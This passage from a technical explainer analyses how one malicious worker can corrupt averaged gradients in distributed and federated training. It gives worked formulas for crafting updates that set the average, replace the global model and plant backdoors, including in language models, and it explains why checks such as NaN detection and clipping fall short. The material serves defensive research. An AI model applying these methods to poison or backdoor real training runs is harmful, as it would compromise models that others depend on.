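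Another reviewer had a more practical complaint and voted against the paper. In the paper's experiments, Krum did much worse than averaging when no worker was Byzantine, and did better only when a third were. The reviewer argued that averaging would remain very competitive at realistic failure rates. That is a fair criticism of the case for using Krum, but it applies more to accidental faults than to sabotage. Under the lemma's assumptions, one informed saboteur among 1,000 workers, a failure rate of 0.1%, controls the average completely.

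In 2017, Chen and colleagues stated without a formal proof that a single Byzantine failure can "completely skew" the average gradient. By March 2018, Yin and colleagues described it as well known that one faulty machine can skew a naive aggregate arbitrarily. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) and *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) still give this vulnerability as the reason for replacing the average with another rule.

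## How training frameworks compute the average

The proof assumes that some procedure adds the workers' vectors, regardless of which machine runs it. Real systems add them in several ways, and in some, no machine ever has all the separate vectors. A machine needs the separate vectors to measure their lengths, compare them or take their median, so it can't do any of these if it receives only their sum.

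### Parameter servers

In the parameter-server design, each worker sends its whole gradient g_i to a central server. The server averages the n vectors, updates the parameters and sends them back to the workers. Because it receives each g_i separately, with its sender identified, the operator can replace the mean with another rule by changing one function on one machine.

The drawback is traffic, because with n workers and d parameters the server receives n·d numbers per round. For a model with 405 billion parameters and two bytes per number, one gradient takes 810 gigabytes, and 128 workers would send about 104 terabytes per step. Operators can split the server into several machines, each responsible for some of the parameters. Each machine then receives all the workers' values for its own parameters, so it can compute the median for each one. To find the length of a worker's whole vector,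 the machines must add up their partial sums of squares, which takes one extra number per worker from each machine.

TensorFlow, Google's training library, offered this design as its standard form of distributed training in the 2010s. In *AGGREGATHOR* (2019), Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues made an early attempt to replace the mean with a rule more resistant to malicious workers. They first had to patch TensorFlow, because any machine in a cluster could run operations on any other, and a malicious worker could therefore overwrite the shared parameters without sending a gradient. The workers in TensorFlow's own distributed example updated the model by overwriting those parameters. The patch made the server ignore such commands.

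The AggregaThor framework has two aggregation rules that need each worker's gradient vector separately. Multi-Krum averages the vectors that lie closest to their neighbours, and Bulyan adds a median-like step for each parameter. The main speed test used 19 workers and one server to train an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters. All the workers were honest, but the rules were set to tolerate four bad ones.

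| Set-up | Time to reach half of TensorFlow's final accuracy | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, mean | 3 min 9 s | – |
| AggregaThor, mean | about 3 min 22 s | 7% |
| AggregaThor, Multi-Krum | about 3 min 45 s | 19% |
| AggregaThor, Bulyan | about 4 min 30 s | 43% |

AggregaThor was 7% slower even with the mean, so Multi-Krum itself added about 11% to the running time and Bulyan about 34%. These percentages would be different in a large run. Both rules compare every pair of vectors, so their computation grows with the square of the number of vectors. But aggregation takes up a smaller share of the time when the gradients take longer to compute, as they do in larger models.

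Damaskinos and colleagues also tested training with one worker sending corrupted data. Ordinary TensorFlow diverged, while AggregaThor trained about as well as TensorFlow did without the bad worker. This is good evidence that one faulty worker can ruin a real training job that uses the mean, but weaker evidence that AggregaThor would stop an attacker, because the worker did not design its vector to get past AggregaThor's aggregation rule.

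### Ring all-reduce

An all-reduce gives every worker the sum of all the vectors without a central machine. In the ring version, each worker sends data only to the next worker. With four workers, A, B, C and D, D sends to A to close the ring. Each worker cuts its gradient into four chunks, so A has a1 to a4, B has b1 to b4, and so on.

The first half of the procedure, called reduce-scatter, takes three rounds. When a worker receives a chunk, it adds its own version and sends the sum on in the next round.

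| | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | A sends a1 to B | B sends b2 to C | C sends c3 to D | D sends d4 to A |
| Round 2 | B sends a1 + b1 to C | C sends b2 + c2 to D | D sends c3 + d3 to A | A sends d4 + a4 to B |
| Round 3 | C sends a1 + b1 + c1 to D | D sends b2 + c2 + d2 to A | A sends c3 + d3 + a3 to B | B sends d4 + a4 + b4 to C |
| Last addition | D adds d1 | A adds a2 | B adds b3 | C adds c4 |

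Each worker now has the finished sum for one chunk. In the second half, called all-gather, the workers pass the finished chunks around the ring for three more rounds, until every worker has them all. Dividing the sums by four gives the mean.

Each worker sends six chunks in all, which is 1.5 times the size of its gradient. With n workers, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradient, which is always less than twice. The *API* reference for Horovod, a distributed-training library that began at Uber, describes its ring all-reduce as bandwidth-optimal.

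This method is efficient, but no machine can inspect another's whole gradient. B receives one unmixed chunk, a1, from A, and everything else it receives is a sum. As a result, no machine except A can compute the length of A's gradient, and none can take the median of the four gradients.

A malicious worker, however, can learn what the proof assumes it knows. Just before D makes the last addition to chunk 1, it receives a1 + b1 + c1, the sum of the other workers' values. To make the average of this chunk U1, D adds 4·U1 − (a1 + b1 + c1).

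D makes the last addition to only one chunk, and for the others it has to estimate what later workers will add. Suppose D is the j-th worker to add to a chunk and assumes that each of the n − j later values will equal the average of the j values so far, including its own honest one. The later values have a total variance of (n − j)·σ², where σ² is the variance of one worker's gradient on that chunk. The error in D's estimate of their sum adds (n − j)²·σ²/j. Together these come to n·(n − j)·σ²/j, and dividing by n² gives the expected squared miss of the average:

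(n − j)·σ²/(j·n)

| Chunk | Workers whose values D has received, separately or summed | D's typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | 0 |
| 2 | B and C | 0.29σ |
| 3 | C | 0.50σ |
| 4 | none | 0.87σ |

In a ring of 1,000 workers, D would add its values to half of the chunks after at least 499 other workers had added theirs. On those chunks, it would typically miss its target by at most 0.032σ, which is no more than the noise in an honest average.

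To exploit this, D has to tamper with the communication software, because an ordinary training program hands over its whole gradient before it receives any sums. Communication libraries also use other arrangements, such as adding gradients along a tree of workers or in network switches, so what a worker can see before the sum is complete varies.

A worker that can tamper with this software also goes beyond the usual threat model, in which the attacker cannot alter the procedure that computes F, because the workers in a ring carry out that procedure themselves. D could discard a1 + b1 + c1 and send 4·U1 as the finished sum, without needing to know what the others sent. Robust aggregation without a server therefore has to guard against incorrect sums as well as false gradients.

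### What PyTorch and Horovod check

PyTorch's basic tool for data-parallel training is DistributedDataParallel (DDP). A design note, PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026), describes the procedure as it stood in version 1.4 and warns that the implementation changes over time:

1. At the start, one process sends its copy of the model to all the others.
2. In each step, every process computes its gradient, working backwards from the last layer. DDP groups the results into buckets.
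3. When a bucket is full, an all-reduce computes its mean across the processes while the computation of the earlier layers continues.
4. DDP waits for all the buckets and stores the averages in the place reserved for the model's gradients. The optimiser then updates the model as if it were training on a single machine.

None of these steps checks the gradient's values. The optimiser receives only the average, so an engineer who later notices a bad update cannot tell which worker caused it unless the job also recorded the separate gradients or statistics about them.

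PyTorch has an optional check for NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined operations such as 0/0. A single NaN makes the whole sum NaN for that parameter. PyTorch's *ProcessGroupNCCL Environment Variables* lists a setting that raises an error if the input to a communication step contains a NaN. The setting is off by default in the source file *ProcessGroupNCCL.cpp* (version 2.6.0). Even when it is on, a finite value of 10³⁰ passes. A malicious worker could also switch the check off, because it runs in the process that submits the input. Other safeguards in the same file deal with processes that crash or get stuck. For example, the error message for a timeout lists vectors of different sizes and operations called in different orders as possible causes.

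Horovod also averages by default. Uber's engineers had started with TensorFlow's parameter servers but found it unclear how to change their training code to use them (Sergeev, 2018). In Horovod, the programmer wraps the usual optimiser in another one that averages the gradients before applying them. Horovod requires the inputs to have the same shape on every worker, but this does not restrict their values. Its TensorFlow interface can also compute a sum, minimum, maximum or product, none of which resists a single bad worker. For example, a worker can push the maximum as high as it likes or make the product zero.

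Horovod handles sparse gradients differently. A sparse gradient stores only the entries that can be non-zero, such as those for the words that occur in a batch. Horovod's *Concepts* explains that an all-gather gives every process these values from all processes. Each worker could therefore inspect the separate contributions, though Horovod only combines them.

Programmers can also replace DDP's all-reduce with their own code, through the interface described in PyTorch's *DDP Communication Hooks*. The built-in hooks mainly save time by compressing gradients, but a programmer could write one that gathers all the gradients and takes their median. In the simplest version, each of the n workers would receive n − 1 full gradients, compared with less than two gradients' worth of data in a ring all-reduce.

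### Sharded training

DDP keeps a full copy of the model on every worker. Training with an Adam-type optimiser commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's records. For 405 billion parameters, that comes to about 6.5 terabytes, far more than one GPU can hold. Sharded training divides this memory among the workers. ZeRO, developed at Microsoft, can divide the optimiser's records alone, the records and the gradients, or all three. PyTorch's Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) divides all three in its full mode.

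With full sharding, each worker permanently stores only its own share of every layer. Just before the workers compute a layer, an all-gather gives each of them that layer's complete parameters, which they discard after use. During the backward pass, a reduce-scatter gives each worker the averaged gradient for its own share, and the worker updates that share. These are the same two operations that make up the ring all-reduce, except that the all-gather distributes parameters instead of averaged gradients.

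FSDP and ZeRO still average the workers' gradients, and neither compares them with one another by default. Training in float16, a number format with a small range, usually includes a check that skips the update if a gradient has overflowed to infinity or NaN, but a large finite value passes this check.

Sharding gives a worker with tampered software another way to attack. If each parameter has only one owner, that owner can ignore the average and send out any values for its share. Under DDP, every worker computes the same update on its own copy of the parameters, so comparing copies would expose a worker that had applied a different update. Full sharding across all workers leaves no second copy to compare.

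### What one worker means in a production run

Large runs combine data parallelism with two ways of splitting a single copy of the model. Tensor parallelism divides the large matrix multiplications inside each layer among several GPUs. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive blocks of layers to different GPUs, which pass intermediate results from one block to the next. For Llama 3, Meta split each layer 8 ways and the stack of layers 16 ways, so one copy occupied 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs.

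In the proof, one worker corresponds to a whole group of 128 GPUs, so an attacker who controls all of them can set the entire average. A single GPU in the group stores about 1/128 of the parameters, or roughly 3.2 billion. For those parameters, it exchanges gradients with the GPUs in the same position in the other 127 groups. An attacker who controls only that GPU can submit a false gradient to set the average for those parameters, but not for the rest.

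A malicious GPU can indirectly disturb the rest of its group's gradient by passing on wrong intermediate results, which honest GPUs then use to compute wrong gradients. But the attacker can't set those gradients freely, since they also depend on what the other GPUs compute, so controlling one GPU gives an attacker much less power than controlling a whole worker.

### Federated averaging

Federated learning uses a form of the parameter-server design called federated averaging. The server sends the current global model G to N participants. Participant i trains it for a while on its own data, ends up with a local model L_i, and returns the difference L_i − G. The server then computes

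G_new = G + (η_s/N)·Σ(L_i − G)

where η_s is the server's learning rate. Suppose G has one parameter, equal to 10, and three participants reach 10.3, 9.9 and 10.4. The differences are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, which sum to 0.6. With η_s = 1, the new value is 10 + 0.6/3 = 10.2, the mean of the local models. With η_s = 0.5, it is 10.1.

Every difference has the same fixed weight, η_s/N, so the lemma applies. To reach a chosen model T, a malicious participant sends (N/η_s)·(T − G) minus the sum of the other differences. If the third participant in the example wants the parameter to become 0 and η_s is 1, it sends 3·(0 − 10) − 0.2 = −30.2. The differences then sum to −30, and the new value is 10 − 30/3 = 0. The backdoor attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaces the whole global model in this way.

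### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation protects participants' privacy by showing a federated server only the sum of their model updates. In one common method, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number to use as a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

Suppose three participants have the values 4, 7 and 1. The first and second share the mask 30, the first and third share −12, and the second and third share 5. In each pair, the participant with the lower number adds the mask.

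| Participant | True value | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 + 30 − 12 = 22 |
| Second | 7 | 7 − 30 + 5 = −18 |
| Third | 1 | 1 + 12 − 5 = 8 |
| Sum | 12 | 12 |

The server learns that the sum is 12 but not what each participant contributed. In practice, participants mask every entry of a vector and let the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. They draw the masks from the whole range, so each masked value looks equally random regardless of the original value. Practical protocols also let the remaining participants help the server remove leftover masks if someone disconnects.

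If the third participant submits 1,000 instead of 1, the sum becomes 1,011. The server may notice that the total is unusual, but it cannot tell who caused it, remove that contribution, or take a median. Some protocols require participants to prove cryptographically that their hidden vectors are within a length limit, but the basic method does not.

### DiLoCo

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) applies the same idea to language models trained on computers that are far apart. As *AUTOLOCO* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, each worker first takes a fixed number H of local steps with AdamW. DiLoCo then averages the workers' parameter changes with equal weights, and a second, outer optimiser uses the result to update the shared model. Each worker's change is called a pseudo-gradient because the outer optimiser treats it like a gradient. *High dimensional theory of two-phase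 optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) analyses a simpler version whose update is the federated averaging formula in different notation.

In DiLoCo, a worker can be a whole datacentre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that methods of this kind often reduce synchronisation by up to a factor of 500. The many contributors who trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised once every 38 minutes. Workers may synchronise through one server, which has access to every pseudo-gradient, or directly with one another, in which case what each worker can access depends on the procedure.

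When workers average only after every H local steps, one bad message affects the progress from all H steps. If the local optimiser is plain SGD, a worker's pseudo-gradient is the learning rate times the sum of its H gradients. With H = 500, a worker that reverses one average undoes about 500 steps of progress, compared with one step in DDP. The bad vector is no easier to spot than in DDP, because the honest vectors are longer too.

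Infrequent averaging also reduces the share of training time spent on checks. A one-minute check at every step would be impractical in DDP, where large runs take a step every few seconds. Running the same check once every 38 minutes would add less than 3% to the training time.

AutoLoCo, a system by He and colleagues, already collects statistics that could help with such a check. It tracks the average squared length of the pseudo-gradients and how well they agree, and uses both to set how long the workers train before the next average. One very long vector would change these figures sharply. AutoLoCo is designed to save communication, so it would respond by averaging more often, and the bad vector would still enter the average.

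## What one corrupted average does to the model

Under plain gradient descent, a worker that controls the average for one round also controls the model's parameters after that round. How long the damage lasts depends on the optimiser, whether the worker attacks again, and whether the honest workers' data reveal what it changed.

### Placing the model in one step

The update is x_new = x − η·F. Suppose the bad worker wants the parameters to become x*, any other list of numbers of the same length. It solves x − η·U = x* for the average it needs:

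U = (x − x*)/η

It then uses the formula from the lemma to find the vector b that produces this average. For example, the toy model with loss (x − 3)² might be at x = 5, with η = 0.1 and five workers. Four of them are honest and send the gradient, 4. To move x to 10, the fifth needs an average of (5 − 10)/0.1 = −50, so it sends 5·(−50) − 16 = −266. The server computes (16 − 266)/5 = −50, and the new parameter is 5 + 5 = 10. The loss rises from 4 to 49, whereas an honest round would have lowered it to 2.56.

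The worker needs x, which every worker in data-parallel training holds, and n and η, which are usually settings of the training program. If it has the wrong value of η, the model moves only part of the way to the target or overshoots it. If the worker in the example uses 0.2 for η, it aims for an average of −25 and the parameter stops halfway, at 7.5.

Not knowing the other workers' gradients matters much less here than it did for setting the average, because an error in the average is multiplied by η before it reaches the parameters. In the example, a worker that treats the honest gradients as zero would send −250, and the parameter would become 9.68. This misses the target by 0.32, less than the 0.4 an honest step would have covered. Even a worker that doesn't know the honest gradients can therefore put the model within about one ordinary step of any x*.

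The vector has to be long because η is small. At Llama 3's peak learning rate of 0.00008, plain gradient descent would need an average of 125 in one entry to move that parameter by 0.01. With 128 workers, the bad one would have to submit about 16,000. (Meta used AdamW, for which this calculation does not hold.)

The attacker has to supply x*. Almost any values, such as a list of zeros, will wreck the model. But to plant one behaviour in a model that otherwise works normally, the attacker must first train such a model, which takes a lot of computing power if the model is very large.

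### Repeating the attack

A single attack does not necessarily stop training from converging, because the honest workers compute their next gradients at the model's new position. In the toy model, each honest step reduces the distance between x and its best value, 3, by a fifth. After the attack moves x to 10, six honest steps bring it closer to 3 than it was before the attack.

If the worker attacks in every round, the model never gets those six steps. Because the worker can repeat its attack, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that one Byzantine worker can prevent convergence. Less frequent attacks can also prevent it. If the worker moves x to 10 in every tenth round, x keeps swinging between 10 and about 3.9.

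Lowering the learning rate η over time, as training schedules usually do, does not help. It shrinks the honest steps, but the attacker can make up for a smaller η by sending a proportionally longer vector.

### How momentum prolongs one bad average

Many optimisers use momentum, which adds up past gradients and lets the old ones fade gradually. In one common form, the optimiser keeps a vector v and computes

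v_new = β·v + F

x_new = x − η·v_new

where β is often 0.9. A bad average U adds U to v in the round in which it arrives. In the next round 0.9·U is still there, then 0.81·U, and so on. Its total effect on the parameters is

η·U·(1 + β + β² + …) = η·U/(1 − β)

With β = 0.9, this is ten times the effect it had in its first round.

| Rounds, counting the bad one | Total effect so far, as a multiple of the first effect |
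|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 9.9 |

Nine-tenths of the effect therefore comes after the bad round. An operator who excludes the worker immediately still has to reset v or restore an earlier copy of it. Momentum also multiplies the honest gradients by ten, so the bad average does not grow relative to them. Some programs multiply F by 1 − β before adding it. The total effect is then η·U, the same as without momentum, but spread over many rounds.

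Momentum also makes it harder for the worker to move the model to an exact point. Suppose v is zero when the worker in the toy example sets the average to −50. The parameter moves from 5 to 10 as planned, but v is now −50, and without further gradients it would carry the parameter on to 55. Honest gradients would oppose this movement. A worker that also controls the next average can set it to 45, which cancels the remaining 0.9·(−50) and leaves the parameter at 10.

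### Experiments in which plain averaging failed

Yin and colleagues measured the damage from one bad machine on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 60,000 training examples, which they split equally among the machines. In two tests, the bad machines replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 1 became an 8, and then computed their gradients as usual. In a third test, the bad machine's labels were random, each machine trained its own model, and the server averaged the finished models once.

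| Model and method | Bad machines | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, averaged gradients | 1 of 10 | 94.3% | 77.3% |
| Logistic regression, models averaged once | 1 of 10 | 91.8% | 83.7% |
| Logistic regression, averaged gradients | 2 of 40 | 88.0% | 76.8% |

None of these machines sent extreme vectors, so the results show the damage from ordinary-looking bad gradients, which is far from the worst case. The 17-point drop in the first row is surprisingly large, given that nine out of ten machines had correct labels. One possible reason is that an image the model has already learned produces a small gradient if its label is right and a large one if it is wrong. The bad machine's share of the average would then grow during training.

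Damaskinos and colleagues' test, in which ordinary TensorFlow diverged, also had only one bad worker. Other well-known experiments used many. Xie and colleagues corrupted six of 20 gradients, and in the draft that Blanchard and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS, about a third of the workers were Byzantine. Blanchard and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and used 4,601 emails for spam detection. One reviewer objected that a single machine could easily handle data sets of this size, so the experiments were more of a simulation than a test of distributed learning. The experiments with many bad workers confirm that averaging fails under heavy attack, but the evidence that one is enough comes from the lemma and the single-worker tests.

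### Replacing the model in federated learning

The 2018 study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues is the clearest test of whether one participant can plant a chosen behaviour. In their version of federated averaging, the server picks only a few participants at random for each round, but N counts everyone enrolled.

The attacker trains a model X that has the planted behaviour and wants X to become the new global model. Each participant's change is added to the global model G with a weight of η_s/N, so the attacker multiplies its own change, X − G, by N/η_s and assumes the other participants' changes cancel out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who call this model replacement, tested it on two tasks.

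| | Image classification | Word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images | Reddit posts from November 2017 |
| Model | ResNet18, 2.7 million parameters | LSTM (an older type of language model), 10 million parameters |
| Participants enrolled (N) | 100 | 83,293 |
| Participants per round | 10 | 100 |
| Server's learning rate (η_s) | 1 | 800 |
| Scaling factor N/η_s | 100 | about 104, rounded to 100 in the paper |
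| Planted behaviour | label certain cars as birds | end a chosen sentence with a chosen word |

The other participants' changes do not have to cancel out exactly. In the image task, nine honest participants each have a weight of 1/100, so together they move the result away from X by only 9% of their average change. In the word task, 99 honest participants move it by about 95% of their average change, which is about as far as the model moves in an ordinary round.

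For the image task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose three kinds of picture: green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a vertically striped wall. They made sure that only the attacker had such pictures. The attacker mixed them with ordinary images while training X, so that the model would learn the false label without getting worse at everything else. For the word task, one aim was to make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

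In the main experiment, the attacker took part in a single round. The global model's accuracy on the planted task immediately rose to almost 100%, and its accuracy on the main task did not fall. An attacker that trained on the same false examples but did not scale up its update failed to plant anything. Averaging gave its update a weight of only about 1/100, so the model moved about 1% of the way towards X.

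A single round was also enough to plant ten sentences in the word-prediction model. Accuracy was at least 90% on each, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Scaling factors below 100 also gave high accuracy on planted sentences, so the attacker does not need to know N and η_s exactly.

The "almost 100%" image result comes from a narrow test. For each kind of car, Bagdasaryan and colleagues held out only three pictures for testing and made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. The test shows that the model had learned more than the exact training images, but three photographs are a small sample of all green cars.

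The single-round experiments also assume that the server has picked the attacker. In the word task, a given participant has a 100 in 83,293 chance of being picked in each round, so it would wait about 830 rounds on average. Further experiments accounted for this by running 100 rounds with random selection and averaging the accuracy on the planted task across them. In the image task, an attacker controlling one participant, or 1% of the total, did as well as a data poisoner controlling 20%. That one participant would take part in about ten of the 100 rounds.

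In the word task, an attacker who could submit any vector reached an average accuracy of 50% with 0.01% of the participants, or about eight. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two figures for how many participants data poisoning would need to do the same: 400 in their introduction, and 2.5%, or about 2,080, in their results. By either figure, an attacker who controlled only the participants' data would need far more of them.

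### When honest updates repair the model

Honest workers reduce the loss on their own data, so they repair damage only to the extent that it raises that loss, and sabotage usually raises it a lot. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues note in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) that the distortion from an attack meant to stop convergence lasts only a few rounds, possibly just one. They don't report a measurement for this claim, but it fits the toy model, which recovered in six steps.

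Recovery depends on the shape of the loss, however. The toy loss is a bowl that gets steeper with distance from the minimum, but a neural network's loss can also have nearly flat regions. Take Q(x) = x²/(1 + x²), which is lowest at 0 and levels off toward 1 as x moves away from 0. If an attacker moves x to 100, the gradient is about 0.000002. With η = 0.1, honest steps would need about 125 million rounds to bring x back to within 1 of the minimum, compared with 21 rounds for the bowl x². If the attack turns a parameter into NaN, no later update can repair it, because subtracting anything from NaN gives NaN. In such cases the operator has to restore a saved copy of the model.

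A planted behaviour can last because honest data rarely trigger it. Suppose a parameter y affects the model only on inputs that contain a certain word. The loss on those inputs is y², so the best value is 0, but an attacker has set y to 1. If a share p of the honest examples contain the word, the average gradient is 2·p·y. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each honest step then multiplies y by 1 − 0.2·p.

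| Share of honest examples with the word | Honest steps needed to halve the planted value |
|---|---|
| all | about 3 |
| 1% | about 350 |
| 0.01% | about 35,000 |
| none | never |

In a real network, each parameter affects the output for many inputs, so ordinary training can disturb a planted behaviour even if its trigger never occurs. Still, the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues fit the pattern in the table. In the word task, planted endings disappeared sooner when the trigger was a common phrase such as "like driving", or when the planted word was fairly rare, such as "Jeep". Even with both, the backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. In the image task, the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars resemble the other participants' images more closely, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite the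 false label.

The word-prediction model's structure also protected rare triggers. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, made up 94% of its parameters, and participants changed only the embeddings of words in their own data. In the image model, accuracy on the planted task dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. The attacker had used a low learning rate to find an X close to the global model. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, most models close to X lacked the backdoor, so the honest participants' larger steps removed it at first, but later training tended to bring it back.

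Timing also made a large difference. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, the model quickly lost a behaviour planted in the very early rounds, when participants' updates all pushed it toward the same common patterns and their combined update was large. Behaviours planted after about 1,000 rounds tended to last, because by then the honest updates mostly reflected each participant's quirks and cancelled out. If training ends soon after the attack, honest updates have no time to remove the planted behaviour.

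Some backdoors from a single participant fade sooner. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a later attack, by another group, that used a higher learning rate on the false examples. Its effect wore off so fast that the attacker had to take part in every round. The attack also changed the model's answer for only one chosen image, which Blanco-Justicia and colleagues considered too little to affect a service significantly.

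### Evidence from language models

Llama 3 has about 40,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two models in these experiments. Model size does not affect the algebra of model replacement, but it might affect how long a planted behaviour survives.

Recent papers on language models study related attacks on federated fine-tuning, in which participants jointly adapt an already trained model, but they don't repeat the test of one participant in one round. *FedGraph* (2026) calls the effect of backdoor attacks in this setting "underexplored" and tests it by adapting attacks that poison training data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) shows that poisoned examples scattered through participants' data can backdoor the shared model even when no participant is malicious. This is consistent with the failure of data poisoning in 2018, when only one participant in a single round had the false examples.

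These systems often train only a small set of parameters and leave the rest of the language model fixed. A malicious participant could then replace only the parameters that the server averages, but it would also have far fewer to train and submit.

In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the attacker is the server, which plants advertisements in a question-answering model. Participants gradually suppressed this backdoor by training their own copies on clean data, with five question–answer pairs per step. The trigger was a topic or meaning, whereas earlier work on language had often used rare words. The authors expect ordinary training to weaken triggers based on topic or meaning, which is consistent with the 2018 experiments, where rare triggers faded more slowly.

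## How far clipping, optimisers and real data limit one worker

Most safeguards in an ordinary training run act on the average, which already includes the malicious worker's vector. They limit how far the model moves in one step but not in which direction. This section applies each safeguard to the five-worker example, in which the honest gradients average (1, 2) and the fifth worker sends (−9, −18) to make the overall average (−1, −2).

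### Clipping after averaging

Clipping replaces any vector v longer than a limit τ with τ·v/‖v‖, which has length τ and the same direction. It is used in training because an occasional very long gradient can destabilise a run. A limit of 1 is common for language models.

The average (−1, −2) has a length of about 2.24. Clipping it to length 1 gives (−0.45, −0.89), which still points in the opposite direction to the honest average (1, 2). Clipping would shorten the honest average by the same factor, so the attack does as much harm, relative to an honest step, as it would without clipping.

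With clipping, the worker can no longer move the model to any point it chooses in a single step. If the learning rate η is 0.1 and the clipping threshold τ is 1, no step can be longer than 0.1. In the toy model with loss (x − 3)², moving x from 5 to 10 would take 50 rounds instead of one.

Common frameworks clip gradients after averaging them. PyTorch's standard clipping function works on the gradients stored with the model, which DDP has already averaged. Horovod has a call that completes the averaging so that the program can clip afterwards.

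### Clipping before averaging

Now suppose a server clips each worker's vector to length 2.5 and then averages. The honest vectors have lengths between 2.16 and 2.34, so they stay as they are. The bad vector has a length of about 20 and shrinks to (−1.12, −2.24). The average becomes

((4, 8) + (−1.12, −2.24))/5 ≈ (0.58, 1.15)

This points the same way as the honest mean and is 58% as long.

A general bound follows from the triangle inequality. Let a be the vector the worker would have sent if it were honest and b the one it sends, both after clipping. Neither is longer than τ, so the average shifts by

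‖b − a‖/n ≤ (‖b‖ + ‖a‖)/n ≤ 2τ/n

In the example, the bound is 2·2.5/5 = 1. If the fifth worker would honestly have sent (1, 2), the actual shift is 0.95. For f bad workers, the bound is 2fτ/n.

Clipping each vector also limits how far one worker can turn the average. Let S be the sum of the clipped honest vectors. If S is longer than the clipping threshold τ, the worker can turn the average away from S by at most the angle whose sine is τ/‖S‖. Here the sine is 2.5/8.94, so the angle is about 16 degrees.

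Clipping protects less when gradients are noisy, because τ has to be about as large as the length of a typical honest gradient to leave most honest gradients intact. For example, if the noise in each honest worker's gradient is ten times as long as the true gradient, the server has to set τ to about ten times the true gradient's length.

| Workers n | Largest shift, 2τ/n, relative to the true gradient |
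|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.5 |
| 128 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

One worker among eight could still reverse a typical step, but one among 128 could not.

Small shifts matter more late in training, when the honest gradients have shrunk but τ is unchanged. In the toy model, suppose four honest workers send 2(x − 3) and a fifth always sends −2.5. The average is zero when 8(x − 3) = 2.5, so training settles at x ≈ 3.31 instead of 3, with a loss of about 0.1 instead of 0. The fifth worker can keep the model this far from its best value but cannot push it further.

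Lowering τ does not solve this problem. Once every honest vector is longer than τ, they all shrink together, and the bad worker's share stays about the same. A low τ also discards information. If the single large gradient in the earlier rare-word example, −50, came from one worker in 100, clipping at 5 would make the average a tenth as large, and the model would learn the word at a tenth of the speed. (Centred clipping, a later refinement, limits each vector's distance from a reference vector instead of its length.)

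Clipping limits a malicious worker only if another machine enforces it. In a ring all-reduce, each worker would have to clip its own vector, and a malicious one could skip this step. A server can enforce clipping if it receives each vector separately or requires the length proofs that some secure-aggregation protocols use.

Clipping can also protect a rule more resistant than averaging in rounds when that rule fails. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* reports a simulation with 15 honest and five bad workers, only some of whom took part in each round. The bad workers behaved honestly until they happened to form a majority of a round's participants, then sent vectors meant to shift the model back to its starting point. A method based on the median converged with clipping and failed without it. The paper acknowledges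 that other attacks might hurt clipping more.

### Adam

Adam, and its variant AdamW, are the standard optimisers for language models. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m_new = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·F

v_new = β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·F²

x_new = x − η·m_new/√v_new

(This leaves out a small constant and a correction for the earliest rounds.) If F stays the same for long enough, m approaches F and √v approaches |F|, so the parameter moves by η per round however large F is.

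In data-parallel training, Adam receives the averaged gradient F, so it limits the size of the step but not its direction. If the fifth worker holds the average at (−1, −2), both parameters rise by about the learning rate η each round, whereas the honest average would lower them by η. Holding the average at (−1,000, −2,000) eventually has the same effect.

But suppose the average for one parameter has long been g, and the worker suddenly makes it an enormous value U for one round. Then m is about (1 − β₁)·U and √v is about √(1 − β₂)·|U|. The step size depends on m/√v, so U cancels out. The table uses β₁ = 0.9 and two common values of β₂.

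| Effect of one enormous average | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in that round | 3.2η | 0.45η |
| Total movement while m fades | 32η | 5.8η |
| Rounds until the excess in v falls to g², if U is a million times g | about 20,700 | about 480 |

The side effect in the last row does not occur with plain gradient descent. While v is inflated, Adam divides the honest workers' gradients by a huge number, so the parameter hardly moves. One bad average can therefore stall parameters for thousands of rounds, unless the operator resets v or restores a saved copy of the run. Clipping the average first makes it much harder to stall all the parameters at once, but the malicious worker could still stall a few by concentrating its vector on them.

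Adam also slows down model replacement. At Llama 3's peak learning rate of 0.00008, a worker that holds the average steady needs about 125 rounds to move a parameter by 0.01. It can go faster by increasing the average each round. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a parameter can move at most about 7.3 times the learning rate per round when β₂ is 0.999, so the worker would still need at least 18 rounds.

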